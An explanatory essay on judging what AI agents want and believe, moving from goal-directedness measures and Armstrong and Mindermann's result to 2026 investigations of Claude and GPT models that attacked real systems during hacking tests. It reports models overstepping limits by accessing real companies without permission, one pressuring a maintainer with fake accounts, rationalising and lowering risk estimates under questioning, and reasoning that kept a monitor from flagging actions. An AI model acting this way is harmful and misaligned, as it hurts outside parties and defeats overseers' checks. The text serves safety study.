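Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best q also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19, using natural logarithms. A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that chose at random would score 0. The score is the average evidence each choice provides against pure chance. After 30 choices by the 80% mouse, the odds against pure chance would typically be about 300 to 1.

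A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect, which seems right. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and always fleeing from cheese is no more accidental than always chasing it. They suggest adding a minus sign to the score for fleeing if the distinction matters. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible score increases with the number of choices.

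*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. These methods depend on which goals the observer thinks of, but two observers who consider the same goals will get the same score from the same behaviour, and their predictions can turn out to be wrong. That is enough for many practical purposes, though it leaves open whether the system really has a goal.

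A low score on a task could also mean that the agent is not good enough to reach its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these explanations by first measuring what a model can do. Suppose a model finds the right price for an item 95% of the time and adds two prices correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, it should succeed about 90% of the time on a task that requires one of each. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, it may not be fully using its abilities. The paper applies this approach to four main tasks and finds that most models are not fully goal-directed. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on work described as safety research could be another example of this gap. However, combining two skills may itself be a skill, so a gap does not necessarily mean the model is unwilling.

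Full goal-directedness is not necessarily desirable, because many ethical principles forbid some ways of achieving a goal. An agent's success also doesn't show that it has the goal its makers intended. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because behaving well may also help a system pursue other goals. It also says that current evidence of deliberate AI scheming is limited and often anecdotal.

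### Opposite goals with the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can never settle what an agent wants. They describe an agent by two things, a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour,

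π = p(R).

Consider a man who orders tea every morning in a café that also sells coffee. At least three explanations fit:

| What he values | How he chooses | What he orders |
|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | Picks what he values most | Tea |
| Coffee over tea | Picks what he values least | Tea |
| Neither | Says "tea" whatever he values | Tea |

The second row works for any agent. For every planner p there is a perverse planner −p, which does with R what p would do with −R. It follows that

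(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so an agent that perfectly pursues a goal and an agent that perfectly pursues the opposite of its own goal act alike in every situation. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation fails too. Reversing both signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The third kind of explanation is simpler than any realistic account of a person, which would have to describe their forgetfulness, impatience and other biases. As with Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the result depends on the language used to write the descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann can rule out strange languages only by appealing to what seems reasonable, so this part of the argument is less rigorous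 than the first.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants to know the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that try to give people what they want. A machine that acted on the second row would bring the man coffee. Someone who only wants to predict his order does not need to choose between the rows.

In practice, observers have seen only some of what an agent would do, so they can often separate explanations by creating a new situation. If the café runs out of tea and the man leaves without ordering, he probably wasn't just saying "tea" out of habit. To rule out the explanation in the second row, we have to assume that he usually tries to get what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which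 suggests that people share many of these assumptions. It is less clear which of them apply to an AI system.

For AI safety, it is often more important to tell a bad goal from a mistaken belief. An agent may harm people because it doesn't care about them, or because it thinks they are fictional. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention so that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence. Under this definition, a model that sincerely believed a company's computers were part of a simulation would not have intended to harm a real company, though it might still have been careless. An experimenter can try to distinguish a bad goal from a mistaken belief by telling the agent the truth and checking whether its behaviour changes.

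### What did Claude believe?

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The models often wrote that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed this. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) described one model, Mythos 5, as "believing it was part of a simulation".

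Six weeks later, Anthropic said in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had now studied three models in depth: Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, and an unreleased research model similar in ability to Mythos 5. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, which it examined more briefly. It used four methods.

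The main method was to read the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 treated 72% of its tool results as part of a simulation, did not address whether another 27% were simulated, and clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% to be from real systems. The research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real. It judged 31% of its evidence to be real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy, and decided that it was in a replica of the whole internet. Much later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

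Some of this difference may be reasonable. The fresh copies saw each result without its context, which included the testers' statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave Mythos 5 a reason to think that genuine-looking results were simulated. But as those results accumulated, Mythos 5 should also have counted them as evidence against the statement, which it never tested systematically.

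Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's website, but assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable and the company had almost the same name as the fictional one. The early Opus 4.6 also usually treated the systems it reached as part of the exercise. Neither model wrote that it was in a simulation. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

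For the second method, Anthropic replayed part of each record, inserted a question and looked at the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. It almost never acknowledged this by the time it carried out the plan. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers said that nobody running the test would read them, and in 13% otherwise. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to denying any risk in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

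In one such exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it revised this to between 1% and 2% or lower, without having learned anything new. A simple model shows what such a revision can achieve. Suppose an action is worth G if the target is simulated and does harm H if the target is real, which has probability p. An agent that weighed these up would go ahead only if

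(1 − p)G > pH.

At a 5% risk, going ahead makes sense only if the harm is less than 19 times as important as the gain. At 1%, the limit rises to 99 times. So an agent that wants to continue can either care less about the harm or lower its estimate of the risk, and its action will be the same. This is a small version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The research model was more forthcoming. Every time Anthropic suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed, and in 28% of answers it changed its mind about being in a simulation. Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The early Opus 4.6 always said it was authorised.

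### Changing the evidence

The third method was to edit the record, rerun the model from that point and see whether it behaved differently. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, which is whether the model would act differently if it learned that its actions had different effects.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still took the next step outside the test environment in about 45% |
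| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Research model | Nothing (run again from the point where it had stopped) | It backed off in 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It never backed off |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It always backed off |
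| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | It accessed the real company's system in about 69% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | About 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was forbidden | About 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.7 are the easiest to interpret. The model already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that didn't change its behaviour. Information about permission changed it a lot, so the behaviour seems to have depended on the model's assumption that it was authorised, which it had hardly ever questioned.

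The edits show that it mattered to the research model whether the target was real. They also show that its decision to stop may have been luck, since it rarely stopped when Anthropic reran it from the same point. In another test, the researchers let it give up without penalty if the exercise was broken. It always did so within four turns of losing its original target, so it apparently did not want the secret no matter what.

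Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. Strong hints changed what it wrote but left its actions almost unchanged, while a plain statement stopped it from continuing by the same route. It may have needed an unusual amount of evidence to accept that the internet was real. Or it may have cared little about possible harm but been willing to obey anything that sounded like a limit. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Under either one, it was reckless to go ahead after writing that the target might be real, as it did in many runs.

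A further test suggests that Mythos 5's behaviour also depended on what it had just been doing. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two models it studied closely. A model's apparent goal at a given moment may therefore partly be a tendency to continue whatever it has started.

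### Looking inside, and deciding what to trust

The fourth method examined activations with natural language autoencoders and a simpler tool called the template lens, which measures how much an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called it simulated. With the lens, traces of words like "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions where the model described its surroundings as simulated, compared with 8.2% in comparable text.

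The descriptions also contained hints that the models were rationalising, or inventing reasons to do what they were going to do anyway. Anthropic found a stable signal of this in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and in 10 of 210 answers in which the research model said it would not attack a real target but carried on. But when a model writes an argument for continuing, a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe that text. Anthropic reported no such analysis for Opus 4.7 or the early Opus 4.6.

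Anthropic says it trusts reasoning text and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure about edited records and activations, whose results depend on technical details and leave more room for interpretation, and it considers the evidence from activations inconclusive on its own. It used AI graders to classify most of the results, and has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

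This ranking seems too generous to the first two methods. Anthropic's mistake in July came from relying on reasoning text, and in its own experiments, answers changed with the wording of the question and with who the model thought would read them. Experience in reading such text does not guarantee that the text is accurate. Editing the evidence has problems too, because a model that resumes halfway through an attack may continue partly because it has already started. But this method directly tests what would make the model act differently. It is also the only one of the four that could work on an agent whose words and activations nobody could read, as long as the experimenters knew how to give it evidence it would understand.

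Reasoning text can also mislead an automatic overseer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led the system to judge that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's incident, the same system flagged nothing when it saw only the actions. It caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning.

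Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight, and no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence showed and what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### A second incident, replayed

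The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with internet access deliberately left on. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. In its first report, AISI said it could not be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

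Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the incident offline at AISI. During long tasks, models periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the responses, or asked it about the maintainer.

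After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 described an attack as harmful and outside the exercise more often than not. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

Anthropic and AISI therefore both found, in different incidents, that evidence that the targets were real changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, so their investigations were not fully independent. Explicit warnings worked less reliably in AISI's replay than in Anthropic's, where a single line stopped the original plan. The momentum effect may help explain this difference, because AISI put its warnings in a summary and then let the model continue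 for up to 50 turns, whereas Anthropic put its line immediately before the decision.

Like Mythos 5, other models showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in this part of AISI's study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three of them, so it depends partly on the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. If so, interviews mostly show how a model answers questions, and are weak evidence of how it will act during a long task.

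The models also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 often took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants have these files too, so the file was not evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other model's. This looks like motivated reasoning, since honest errors would presumably go both ways. But the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be bad, which weakens the evidence. Among the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained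 any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

Because these replays were simulations, they could mislead in either direction. For example, a model may look more dangerous than it is if it attacks because it has correctly worked out that nobody is real. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did so only when they had correctly written that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because the July incident showed that a model can write the same thing when it is false.

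A model may also behave better because it suspects that researchers are testing it. Opus 5.5 was the only model that did not attack in AISI's replay. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be in a test, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if it suspected nothing.
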